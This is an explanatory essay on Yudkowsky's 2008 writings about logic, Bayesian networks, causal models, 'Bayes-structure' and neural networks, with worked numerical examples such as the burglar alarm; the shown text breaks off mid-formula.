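Here "not earthquake" holds whenever the program cannot prove that there was an earthquake. The program infers a burglar from the alarm alone, but not from the alarm and an earthquake together. If there is a police report, it infers a burglar regardless of what else has happened. These conclusions are all correct, so the example alone does not show that the logical approach fails.

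The approach gets harder to use as the database grows. If a passing lorry can also set off the alarm, somebody has to add that exception to the first rule, and then another for power cuts. Rules can also conflict. In a well-known example, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic then allows two sets of conclusions, and a program that accepts only what they share cannot conclude whether Nixon was a pacifist. (Probability theory alone doesn't settle this either, since the share of pacifists in each group does not determine the share among Quaker Republicans.) The program also has to check that nothing contradicts b before using a rule, and no algorithm can always do this for statements in first-order logic.

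### The alarm in numbers

Yudkowsky believed that Bayesian networks had solved this kind of problem much more elegantly. He did not work through an example, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives numbers for one. In its network, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm". On a given day, the probability of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002, and the two are independent. The probability of the alarm depends on whether each happens. For each combination of burglary and earthquake outcomes, multiplying the probabilities of the two outcomes by the probability of the alarm given both gives the probability that the combination occurs and the alarm sounds.

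| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of alarm | Probability of combination and alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.001 × 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.0000019 |
| Yes | No | 0.94 | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.94 = 0.0009381 |
| No | Yes | 0.29 | 0.999 × 0.002 × 0.29 = 0.0005794 |
| No | No | 0.001 | 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 = 0.0009970 |

The last column adds up to 0.0025164, the overall probability of an alarm. The first two rows include a burglary, so

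P(burglary | alarm) = (0.0000019 + 0.0009381) / 0.0025164 ≈ 0.37.

The alarm has made a burglary hundreds of times more likely, but its probability is still below 50%. The program with the two rules would have inferred that there was a burglar.

If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain possible:

P(burglary | alarm, earthquake) = 0.0000019 / (0.0000019 + 0.0005794) ≈ 0.003.

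Confirming an earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary from 37% to about 0.3%. This effect is called explaining away, in which confirming one cause of the alarm removes most of the reason to believe in the other. It follows from the same six numbers, without a separate rule that earthquakes cancel burglaries. A lorry or a power cut would have a similar effect once someone added it to the network as another cause.

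The network can also include a police report, with an arrow from "burglary" to "report". Suppose, for illustration, that the police report a burglary with probability 0.8 if there was one and 0.0001 if there was not, whatever the alarm does. The report then multiplies the odds of a burglary by 0.8/0.0001, or 8,000.

| Evidence about the house | Probability of burglary, no news of an earthquake | Probability of burglary, earthquake confirmed |
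|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Alarm | 37% | 0.3% |
| Police report | 89% | 89% |
| Alarm and police report | 99.98% | 96% |

If the owner learned of the burglar only from the police, the earthquake makes no difference. If the alarm had sounded too, the earthquake cancels most of the evidence from the alarm but none of the evidence from the police report. This is the behaviour Yudkowsky wanted. The network gives the probability of a burglar given the current evidence, and the owner recalculates it when the evidence changes. The owner never has to retract "there is a burglar", because the network never asserts it separately from the evidence.

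### How the network updates

The calculation above lists every combination of causes, which is impossible with fifty of them. Yet people seem to update their beliefs easily and with little attention. Kinney explains that this puzzle motivated Pearl's 1986 paper. Pearl proposed that each variable exchange short lists of numbers, called messages, with the variables directly connected to it.

In the alarm network, "earthquake" sends "alarm" its current probabilities, 0.002 for yes and 0.998 for no. When the alarm sounds, "alarm" uses them to work out how probable the sound was in each case that "burglary" has to consider:

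- With a burglary: 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.94 × 0.998 ≈ 0.940
- Without one: 0.29 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.998 ≈ 0.0016

It sends these two numbers to "burglary", which multiplies them by its own starting probabilities, 0.001 and 0.999. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives 37% again. If an earthquake is confirmed, the message from "earthquake" changes to 1 and 0, and the message to "burglary" becomes 0.95 and 0.29. The alarm is now about three times as likely with a burglary as without one, down from about 600 times. The calculation at "burglary" uses no information about earthquakes beyond the message it receives.

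Yudkowsky had described the main precaution in an earlier essay, *Fake Causality*. A variable passes evidence on to every neighbour except the one it came from, so each piece of evidence counts exactly once. Without this rule, the alarm would raise the probability of a burglary, which would make the alarm seem more credible, and the two would keep reinforcing each other. He thought believers in phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain fire, had made this mistake. They inferred phlogiston from the heat and brightness of fire, and then treated the heat and brightness as something phlogiston had predicted.

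On a graph without loops, these messages give exactly the answer that probability theory requires. Yudkowsky pointed out that the method is parallel, asynchronous and decentralised. Two days earlier, in *Selling Nonapples*, he had mocked people who offered such words as a plan for AI, but here they describe an algorithm that has already been specified and proved correct.

The guarantee no longer holds if the network contains loops. For example, if burglars take advantage of earthquakes, the network needs another arrow from "earthquake" to "burglary". The three variables then form a triangle, and evidence can travel round it and be counted again as if it were new. A program can avoid this by merging several variables into one, but the tables may become enormous. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in networks of arbitrary shape is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast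 in every case. Yudkowsky's claim is accurate because he limited it to "non-loopy" networks, but that leaves out many of the networks people want to use.

### What the arrows add to probability

Arrows in a Bayesian network encode conditional independence, where two variables may be informative about each other in general but not once a third is known. In Yudkowsky's example from *Fake Causality*, rain makes a pavement wet and the water makes it slippery. Slipperiness is evidence of rain, but not to someone who already knows that the pavement is wet. The alarm network has the opposite pattern, because burglaries and earthquakes start out independent and become informative about each other only when the alarm sounds.

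These facts do not always determine which way the arrows should point. *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* uses a similar example, with a table of probabilities for rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery one. If we reverse both arrows in the chain from rain to wet to slippery and recalculate the tables, every combination of the three variables has the same probability as before, so no amount of observation could distinguish the two networks. Reversing the arrows in the alarm network requires an extra arrow between "burglary" and "earthquake", and seven numbers in the tables instead of six, but the reversed network would still describe the same probabilities correctly.

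The two pavement networks differ when somebody interferes. If a person pours oil on the pavement, it becomes slippery and the chance of rain stays the same. Anyone who read the reversed arrows as causes would expect the oil to change the weather. Pearl's later work made this distinction precise, and *Patterns of inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the general method. To represent an intervention, one sets a variable to a value regardless of its former causes, an operation that Pearl writes as "do". In the alarm network this means deleting the table for "alarm" and fixing the alarm as on. The result is

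P(burglary | alarm) ≈ 0.37, but P(burglary | do(alarm)) = 0.001.

An owner who hears the alarm has reason to think a burglary is more likely, but an owner who sets it off with the test button learns nothing about burglars. A causal model can be used to calculate the probability of a burglary in both cases, while a table of probabilities is enough only for the first unless someone also specifies which variables are causes.

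Very little of this is in Yudkowsky's 2008 essays. *The Nature of Logic* mentions effects with more than one possible cause and refers readers to Pearl's 1988 book, but it does not discuss interventions. Its argument is about handling uncertain evidence, which a network with reversed arrows could do just as well, so it is not a case for causal models in particular.

### Replies on behalf of logic

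Yudkowsky wrote that retracting a conclusion "goes completely against the nature of first-order logic". That is true, but it is too harsh on the researchers who developed other logics that allow retraction. By 1990 they had identified a core set of rules for reasoning with "usually". One of these, cautious monotony, lets us infer that birds with feathers usually fly if birds usually fly and usually have feathers. According to the encyclopedia's entry on nonmonotonic logic, several quite different theories support exactly the same core rules. One is a probability theory developed by Ernest Adams and Pearl, in which "A's are usually B's" means, roughly, that the probability of B given A is as close to 1 as anyone likes.

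This reading needs probabilities near 1, because a chain of two "usually" statements can fail if "usually" only means "more likely than not". Suppose three quarters of vegans are environmentalists, two thirds of those avoid palm oil, and no other vegans do. Then most vegans are environmentalists and most vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, but only half of all vegans avoid it. The rule "an alarm usually means a burglar" does not qualify under either reading, since the probability of a burglar given an alarm is only 37% with the textbook numbers.

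Nonmonotonic logic and probability are therefore closer than Yudkowsky suggests. The logic is a reasonable summary of what probability implies when exceptions are rare, and it can be useful when nobody knows the probabilities. Researchers still work on it, and Strasser (2025), in *Nonmonotonic logic*, treats such logics as models of the reasoning that doctors use in diagnosis and scientists use to interpret experiments. Bayesian networks work better when the uncertainty is large or when evidence from several sources has to be weighed, and both conditions hold for the burglar alarm.

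A more basic objection is that probability cannot replace logic because it covers only part of what logic does. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether a logical database is just a Bayesian one in which every probability is 100%. This is true for propositional logic, which deals only in whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", because the laws of probability reduce to its rules when every probability is 0 or 1. First-order logic (also known as predicate logic) can also represent the parts of a statement and express relations between things, as in "every vertebrate has a father".

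David Chapman, who built the AI program Pengi with Phil Agre, made this objection at length in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, a chapter of his web book *Meaningness*. In his examples, borrowed from Lewis Carroll, someone might write P(boojum | snark) = 0.4 to mean that 40% of snarks are boojums. Strictly, the formula does not specify that the snark and the boojum are the same creature, so a reader who knew that Carlotta was a snark might conclude that Edward had a 40% chance of being a boojum. People avoid this mistake because they understand what the writer meant. When a statement involves several things, such as a person, a cave and a monster near the person, that understanding is no longer enough, and the writer needs "for all" and "there exists" to keep track of them.

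The burglar alarm network has the same limitation, because it describes only one house. A street of a thousand houses has a thousand possible burglaries and a thousand alarms but only one possible earthquake, and if three hundred alarms sound at once, an earthquake is by far the best explanation. A programmer could draw all 2,001 variables by hand, but would rather use predicate logic to write "for every house x, a burglary at x or an earthquake can set off the alarm at x".

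Chapman mainly blamed the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had written that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for "inference of any kind". Defenders of this view often cite Richard Cox's 1946 theorem that any reasonable numerical measure of belief must obey the laws of probability. Chapman replied that the original proof had errors, which others have since repaired, and that the theorem in any case covers only propositional logic. But he accepted that probability has no serious practical rival for reasoning about uncertainty.

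Some of Jaynes's readers defended him against Chapman. Blais (2016), in *Probability Does Extend Logic*, looked for a logical conclusion that probability could not handle and found none. He thought most of Chapman's objections concerned notation and the ambiguity of English. Kevin Van Horn (2017), in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, also defended Jaynes, but he agreed with Chapman about predicate logic and said he had thought the point too obvious to mention. A commenter on his reply objected that a single number cannot always represent a degree of belief. Van Horn answered that a newer theorem derives probability from propositional logic without assuming that a single number is enough.

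Chapman was right about what the bare formulas can express, but he went too far when he said that probability could not apply evidence to general statements. His example was the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose a DNA test makes it 99% probable that Arthur is Edward's father, 99% probable that Harold is, and 99% probable that the two are different individuals. Chapman asked how this should change the general belief and said that the question was outside the scope of probability theory. Predicate logic shows that the three statements together contradict the general belief, given that Edward is a vertebrate. Their uncertainties add up to 0.03, so by the theorem about uncertain premises, the general belief can have a probability of at most 3%.

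Evidence can also support a general statement, although the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to "all snarks are boojums" and otherwise expects each snark to be a boojum with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. After ten snarks that all turn out to be boojums, the probability of the general statement is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.99.

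Someone who started with a probability of zero would stay at zero after any number of snarks. Probability theory gives a rule for updating, but it doesn't determine which of these two people started with the right probability.

Researchers have also built logics that contain both quantifiers and probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them can express "more than 75% of birds fly", which is about a bird picked at random, and others can express "Tweety probably flies", which is about one bird in different possible worlds. In ordinary first-order logic, a program that searches long enough will find a proof of any valid inference, but in general no program can do this for first-order logics of probability.

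*The Nature of Logic* does not make Jaynes's claim, so Chapman's objection does not refute the paper. Yudkowsky said logic has its own uses, and he noted that a programmer could describe a Bayesian network inside a logical database, though he saw no reason to do so. The objection does count against his wider view that probability theory unifies AI, because a mind that reasons about many things and their relations needs something like quantifiers in addition to probability.

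Chapman also argued that neither logic nor probability explains where a model comes from. Yudkowsky had said much the same about the Socrates database, whose designers "weren't even looking at the interesting parts of the problem." But this complaint also applies to the alarm network. Someone chose burglaries, earthquakes and alarms as the variables, drew the arrows and supplied the six numbers. A program can learn the numbers from data, and sometimes some of the arrows, but the standard methods start from a list of variables that a person has chosen.

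## The claim that every accurate mind has Bayesian structure

In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky argued that any process that reaches true beliefs must somewhere behave in a roughly Bayesian way, even if its builders had never heard of Bayes. He called whatever behaves this way "Bayes-structure". This is his broadest claim about probability, and it does not depend on Bayesian networks, whose variables someone has to choose. The argument starts from the idea that knowledge is mutual information between a mind and the world, and that such information cannot appear without interaction.

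### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a system's possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy H is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a system with four equally likely states has 2. The mutual information between a mind M and some part of the world Y is

I(M; Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − H(M, Y),

where H(M, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If they are independent, the mutual information is zero.

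Suppose a sensor reports how a fair coin landed and is right 90% of the time. The coin and the report each have 1 bit of entropy. Together they have four possible combinations: two in which the report is right, each with probability 0.45, and two in which it is wrong, each with probability 0.05. Their joint entropy is

2 × 0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 1.469 bits,

so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.469, or about 0.531 bits. A sensor that is right nine times in ten therefore gives only slightly more than half the information that a perfect one would. A sensor that is right half the time gives none.

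### The argument from thermodynamics

Yudkowsky connected mutual information to physics in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. He relied on Liouville's theorem, which implies that many possible starting states of a closed physical system cannot lead to fewer final ones. One part of the system can become more orderly only if another becomes less so, which is why a refrigerator heats the kitchen.

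Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that cools a gas by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. In Yudkowsky's version, a glass of water has four equally likely states, and the demon's memory always matches the actual one. The water and the memory have 2 bits of entropy each and share 2 bits of mutual information, so their joint entropy is also 2 bits. Because the demon knows which state the water is in, it can always move the water to state 1. The water then has no entropy. The memory still has 2 bits, but it no longer carries any information about the water, so the demon has used up its knowledge. If it could get more knowledge without increasing entropy elsewhere, it could go on cooling things forever, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

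Yudkowsky concluded that a mind cannot gain mutual information with something without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. A mind that knew nothing about a system and later has 10 bits of information about it must have encountered evidence in between and processed some of it in the right direction. He compared this to seeing a machine turn a wheel with no visible source of power, which would lead a sensible observer to look for a hidden battery.

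The part about interaction holds without thermodynamics. Two systems that start out independent stay independent, whatever each does, if nothing passes between them or reaches both from a common source. The part about work is more debatable. Many physicists hold that the unavoidable work comes from erasing a memory before its next use, not from the observation itself. Yudkowsky mentioned this view but thought the difference was only one of wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, attempts to settle whether computation has a fundamental thermodynamic cost have exposed many open questions.

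One reader offered the human brain as a counterexample to the main thesis, because evolution could produce a brain that grows up with correct beliefs its owner never inferred from anything. Another reader replied that natural selection had done the inferring. In the simplest models, a gene variant with frequency p and fitness f has frequency p × f/F in the next generation, where F is the average fitness. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the frequency as the prior probability and the fitness as the likelihood. The thesis then survives the counterexample, but the Bayes-structure is in the process that produced the mind, and a brain with accurate beliefs may do little updating of its own.

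### From using evidence to following Bayes' rule

Thermodynamics shows that a mind needs evidence, but not that it must update on that evidence by Bayes' rule. A sensor that is right only 10% of the time has the same 0.531 bits of mutual information with the coin as one that is right 90% of the time, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse its reports. A mind that took the faulty sensor's reports at face value would have this information and still be wrong 90% of the time.

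A separate argument about accuracy fills this gap. Suppose a mind assigns a probability to each outcome, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, and scores fall steeply for confident mistakes. The table shows the average score of a mind that uses the 90% sensor, for different probabilities it could assign to whatever the sensor reports.

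| Probability given to the sensor's report | Average score | Gain over ignoring the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.005 | −2.005 |
| 0.5 | −1.000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.795 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | −0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | −0.677 | 0.323 |
| 0.999 | −0.998 | 0.002 |

The best choice is 0.9, the value Bayes' rule gives, and the gain then equals the mutual information. No other way of using the sensor can do better on average. An underconfident mind that assigns 0.6 still gains something, so "vaguely Bayesian" is about as much as Yudkowsky could claim. A mind that assigns 0.999 gains almost nothing from the sensor.

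This result assumes that the mind starts with the right probabilities. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, a mind that starts at 50% and updates perfectly on the sensor will score worse than one that ignores the sensor and always gives heads a 99% probability. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comments, saying that a mind needs Bayes-structure to find the truth but may still fail if its starting probabilities are wrong.

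### A limit on all minds, or a plan for building one

Yudkowsky's remarks about probability support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that any accurate mind, however it came to exist, must approximate the standard set by probability theory. The second is that researchers should build AI from explicit probabilities and causal models that they understand.

The clearest support for the constraint reading is in *Beautiful Probability*, another 2008 essay, where Yudkowsky wrote that an approximation "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". He compared the ideal to a Carnot engine, the most efficient engine that physics allows. An engine that runs between a hot source at temperature T₁ and a cold one at T₂ can convert at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it absorbs into work. With temperatures of 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is one half. This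 limit applies to every such engine, whatever its design. A Carnot engine would still be impractical in a car, because an engine reaches the limit only by running infinitely slowly, which delivers no power.

His example from statistics was linear regression, which fits a line to data by making the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose each measurement y equals w × x plus random noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that before seeing any data, a statistician expects w to be near zero, with a bell curve of standard deviation τ. By Bayes' rule, the most probable w is the one that minimises

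Σ(y − wx)² + (σ²/τ²) × w².

This is regularised regression, which statisticians often use because it tends to predict better than plain regression. Given a single measurement with x = 1 and y = 4, plain regression sets w to 4. If σ and τ are equal, regularised regression sets w to 2, halfway between the data and the prior expectation of 0. A program can do this calculation without storing any probabilities, but it recovers only part of the Bayesian answer because it returns one value of w without its uncertainty.

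Other passages are closer to the design reading. In *Selling Nonapples* Yudkowsky praised Thrun's probabilistic methods and his language CES. In *The Nature of Logic* he called Bayesian networks "the real solution" to problems like the burglar alarm. He also wrote in *Beautiful Probability* that anyone who can do the exact Bayesian calculation with all the available knowledge is "done", because no other method will be more accurate. But these recommendations cover noisy sensors, effects with several possible causes, and problems small enough to calculate exactly, so they do not amount to a plan for AI in general.

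The constraint reading does not imply the design reading. The regression program satisfies the constraint fairly well without explicit probabilities, and an evolved brain might too. The inference needs a further engineering claim, that people can come closer to the ideal by writing down probabilities than by letting a system learn in some other way, and no theorem about ideal updating supports that claim. The design reading does not imply the constraint reading either. As LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* notes, a person can use Bayes' theorem as a tool without treating it as a standard for judging other methods.

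### How far the essays go

Yudkowsky's thesis about Bayes-structure in the 2008 essays covers reaching true beliefs, but not choosing goals or acting on them. It states what an accurate mind needs, not everything that goes into one. Causation plays no part in the argument. A mind that only watched the weather could be perfectly Bayesian about rain and wet pavements even if it believed that wet pavements cause rain. The essays therefore stop well short of claiming that intelligence consists of probability and causal structure.

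*Logical or Connectionist AI?* treats Bayesian networks as one more algorithm, not as the answer. One commenter still suspected that they were "the hot new delicious lemon glazing" from Yudkowsky's own parody. That objection would have been fair if he had argued that Bayesian networks would succeed because logic and neural networks had failed.

### Whether the thesis is empty

When MinibearRex reran the essay in 2012, a reader called Shmi objected that if "vaguely Bayesian" only means learning from past experience, the thesis is "vacuously true and so not much of an insight". Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, where he wrote that calling a kind of thinking Bayesian without showing how the probabilities flow gives "nothing but a password", or at best a hint at the form an answer would take.

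The thesis does exclude some things, as a case that *Beautiful Probability* takes from Jaynes shows. Two researchers test the same treatment. One plans to stop after exactly 100 patients, and the other plans to continue until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both end up with 100 patients and 70 cures. Traditional significance tests may reach different verdicts, because the two plans could have produced different data. But for any cure rate p, the probability of the actual sequence of cures and failures is p⁷⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰ in both hospitals. The data therefore favour a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by the same factor in each,

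(0.7/0.6)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.4)³⁰ ≈ 8.7.

Yudkowsky concluded that at least one of the traditional analyses must ignore relevant information or do the wrong calculation. Defenders of those analyses can reply that the second researcher's plan produces false alarms more often, which a regulator has good reason to care about. But that reply is about how trustworthy a plan is over many trials, while Yudkowsky was asking what these particular results show. People disagree about the answer, so the thesis must have some content.

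Shmi's objection has more force against the search for hidden Bayes-structure in methods that already work. With enough freedom to choose the prior, a statistician can make many procedures look Bayesian. For example, someone who tries ten values of the penalty in regularised regression and keeps the best can always work out afterwards which τ it corresponds to. That description is correct, but it did not predict which penalty would work best. A prior explains something only if it comes from somewhere other than the method's success or predicts a result that nobody has looked at yet.

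### Whether an impossible calculation can be a standard

Exact updating is impractical for most real problems. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that nobody can calculate the airflow around a Boeing 747 atom by atom either, but the plane is still made of atoms. He returned to the subject in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), after David Chapman asked in a Twitter exchange whether it is good to have an ideal that nobody can achieve even in principle.

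Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to a maze. Every maze that has a way out has a shortest route, although a person inside may be unable to tell which turns are on it. A sensible person with a poor memory might keep their left hand on the wall and follow it, which works if walls connect the entrance to the exit. Comparing the route they walked with the shortest one shows how much room there is for improvement, and might lead someone to write a phone app that maps the maze. In the same way, Yudkowsky said, Bayes' rule is first of all a fact about which updates score best on average, and it becomes advice only for people who want accurate beliefs and can do the calculation. He agreed that some enthusiasts mistake it for a recipe and would benefit from hearing about other tools.

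Yudkowsky had already distinguished laws from tools in the 2008 essay, so this was mostly a clarification. But the maze example also corrects his earlier claim that a method works to the extent that it resembles the ideal, which isn't generally true. Someone following the left-hand wall who makes a single right turn, because that turn is on the shortest route, may end up circling a detached section of wall forever. Copying one step of the ideal can therefore make things worse. It is safer to claim that no method's average score can be higher than the ideal's.

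Richard Ngo argued in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) that the Bayesian ideal may tell us little about thinking. He compared an ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, an AI imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists of a gigantic lookup table. If someone filled the table with the best response to every input for the next million years, Blockhead would behave like a perfect agent without reasoning, and nobody would study it to learn how reasoning works. Ngo thought the same was true of an ideal Bayesian, because it would have to simulate every possible universe. He also pointed out that it would gain nothing from testing its theories with predictions made in advance, though doing so helps people a great deal.

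A commenter replied that writing equations on a car's engine will not make it more efficient, but that a good engine designer should still know about the Carnot limit. Another described a large company's spelling checker that multiplied a prior by the evidence, though nobody there knew this any more. Its programmers had added two adjustable exponents to the evidence, which took different values when fitted to data. The commenter saw no reason in Bayes' rule for the values to differ, so they investigated and found that the test data overlapped with the training data. Fixing the overlap and making the exponents equal improved the program. This is only one person's story, but it shows how Bayes' rule can be useful as a standard to someone who never does the full calculation. Ngo's point still applies to anyone who expects the ideal to reveal how a mind works inside.

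A harder problem is that exact updating assumes a mind already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. In an example critics have discussed, someone gives a 98% probability to the United States existing in 2100 and 98% to California being a US state then, and treats the two as independent. The person then notices that the second implies the first. Removing the impossible combination and rescaling the rest raises the first probability to 99.96%, so the estimated risk that the country will disappear falls from 2% to 0.04% without any news about the country. Treating the two as independent was a mistake, but people constantly form beliefs before working out how they are connected. Yudkowsky said in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* that he was leaving logical truths aside because he was still working out the formalism. The constraint is therefore exact only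 for a mind with unlimited time to think.

### Where hypotheses come from

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses on a list, but it does not add new ones. Suppose someone considers only two possibilities, a fair coin and a two-headed one, and sees twenty results that alternate between heads and tails. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the fair coin ends up with a probability of 100%. If the list had also included a machine that alternates, starting with heads, at a probability of only one in a thousand, the same results would have raised it to

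0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × (1/2)²⁰) ≈ 0.999.

The rule works perfectly in both cases, and in the first it gives a bad answer with complete confidence.

Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation and favours short ones, solves this problem in theory. LessWrong describes it as theoretically optimal but impossible to use directly. A defender of the constraint reading can add that good guesses also need evidence. A scientist who narrows a million equally likely hypotheses to ten that include the right one has gained nearly 17 bits of information, which must have come from somewhere. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how the scientist narrowed them. Finding good hypotheses may be most of what makes a mind intelligent, and the thesis explains very little about how it is done.

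### What would count as evidence

The claim that Bayesian updating has the best average score is a theorem, so no experiment could refute it. If a method seemed to beat it, the method probably used extra information or the comparison contained an error, as with the spelling checker. But researchers can test the claim that successful minds contain recognisable Bayes-structure. They can take a system that nobody designed to use probabilities, give it problems for which the correct Bayesian answer is known, and check whether its answers match on cases unlike those it learned from. They can also look for internal quantities that track those probabilities and see whether changing them changes the system's answers as expected. Researchers have tried both on trained neural networks. A system that stayed accurate over a wide range of new problems, with nothing inside it tracking the evidence in this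 way, would count against the claim.

The design reading depends on engineering results. Stanley's victory in the desert supports it if Yudkowsky was right about why the car won. The reading would gain more support if systems with explicit probabilities and causal models beat learned ones that had the same data and computing power. If an opaque network won instead and turned out to represent probabilities internally, that would support the constraint reading and count against the design reading. Someone who cares mainly about safety might still prefer a weaker system that its designers understand, but would need evidence that explicit models make a system's behaviour easier to predict.

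## What the essays said about neural networks, and whether it was a forecast

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks by gradient descent, became the dominant method in AI in the decade after these essays. Readers have since gone back to them to see whether Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks would fail. He never wrote that they would, but he mocked enthusiasm for them in several essays, and some of his arguments seem to count against the networks themselves as well as the way they were marketed.

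This section grades each claim by how firmly Yudkowsky made it. A claim is "stated" if he asserted it, "implied" if his argument depends on it or leads directly to it, and "tone" if only his mockery suggests it.

### An old idea that people took for new

In *The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007), Yudkowsky observed that people who tell others to think outside the box usually point out where the outside is. His example from AI was that outsiders who wanted a revolutionary idea always came up with neural networks. He wrote that they had been doing so for three decades and there was still no general intelligence.

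The essay is about originality. Someone who sets out to build an original mousetrap usually wants others to see them as original, but trying to build the best possible mousetrap may also produce something new, because every improvement is a change. Yudkowsky wrote that truth and good design do not depend on novelty, and that 2 + 2 = 4 even though everyone else thinks so too.

By that standard, neural networks are no worse for being old. Yudkowsky accepted this a year later in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, writing that not every old idea is bad. He also said that 30 years without real AI did not justify "any conclusions in particular" about networks. He only wanted people to stop presenting them as the latest revolution.

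The 2007 essay does not argue that networks would fail, but hardly any reader would conclude from it that Yudkowsky expected them to succeed. One early commenter gave a fair answer to the essay's tone, objecting that networks were already used successfully in many fields and that the lack of human-level AI did not condemn them.

### Why resemblance to a brain proves little

Yudkowsky makes his main argument in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *Failure By Analogy*. The promoters of neural networks he had in mind reasoned that because the brain is intelligent and is a large parallel network of simple units, a similar artificial network should become intelligent too. He replied that an earthworm's brain is also a parallel network of neurons, so those features cannot be enough for intelligence. He added that the units in an artificial network resemble real neurons about as much as a ball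 bearing resembles a foot.

He contrasted this with a computer chip, which can add because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out. The chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. If the chip gives 5 for 2 + 2, the designers can look for the faulty step. Someone who builds a network because it is like a brain, and finds that it isn't intelligent, has no such step to look for, because the resemblance was the only reason to expect success.

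The contrast is overstated for networks that learn. Backpropagation measures a network's error and reduces it, even if nobody can identify the step that went wrong. A builder can also test the network on new examples, which gives a reason unrelated to brains to expect success.

Yudkowsky suggested judging an argument by how shocked its author could reasonably be if its conclusion turned out to be false. An astronomer who has tracked the planets and confirmed general relativity to many decimal places could reasonably be very shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars. Someone who expects house prices to rise next year because they have never fallen should not be so shocked if they fall. He put the argument that neural networks should be intelligent because they resemble brains in the same category as the one about house prices.

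Yudkowsky accepted some uses of analogy. A person who once crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably try another log, and mathematicians use analogies to guess at results that they then prove. Several readers thought this conceded most of his argument. Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was "just saying 'prefer better analogies'", and another commenter called analogies great generators of guesses.

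Bayes' rule shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that a network of simple units is what makes brains intelligent, as opposed to being merely what brains are made of. The evidence is that every intelligent animal has neurons. If the hypothesis is true, that evidence is certain. If evolution could only ever have built brains from neurons, the evidence is equally certain when the hypothesis is false, and the probability stays at 10%. If evolution would have used something else half the time, the probability rises to

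0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18.

Yudkowsky suggested that neurons might be just "what brains happen to be made out of", because evolution could not produce transistors. He thought a brain's abilities might come mainly from the long selection that shaped it. He did not show this, but the people who relied on neural networks' resemblance to brains had not shown that the resemblance mattered either.

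He used a similar argument against calculations of computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used such calculations in his 1988 book *Mind Children* to predict that machines would match people in about 40 years. Yudkowsky attacked a version in which the brain performs some number of operations a second, such as 10¹⁷, so a neural network running on a machine of the same speed will be intelligent. He asked its supporters to explain, without pointing to a brain, why that number was the right one. If the estimate of the brain's speed is right, the brain does show that 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough for a machine running the right program, but knowing the number doesn't help anyone find that program.

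In the most contested sentence, from *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky wrote that building a computer as a neural network and expecting it to think was like giving it the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. He allowed one exception, for a network as similar to human brains as those brains are to each other. He more likely meant that nothing less similar would justify inferring thought from resemblance alone. That reading fits the rest of the essay, and the surrounding paragraphs are all about what a person is entitled to conclude. If he meant instead that nothing less similar could think, his own example of the aeroplane refutes the claim, since an aeroplane flies without being nearly as similar to a bird as birds are to each other.

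When commenters complained that no serious researcher reasoned so badly, Yudkowsky named a company project called Artificial Development, which had raised millions of dollars, and said that this style of thinking had been popular in the 1980s. He was criticizing a way of arguing for neural networks in this exchange, and he added that he had "nothing but respect" for researchers who knew that gradient descent was good for some things and not others.

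### What the Wright brothers knew

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was with flight. Machines that flapped their wings like birds did not fly. Before their aeroplane flew, the Wright brothers calculated that it would, and Yudkowsky was fairly confident that birds did not appear in their final calculations. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he added that someone who knows only that birds "magically fly" needs a concept of aerodynamic lift to see how a machine unlike a bird could fly.

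The comparison leaves out how the brothers got their numbers. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C,

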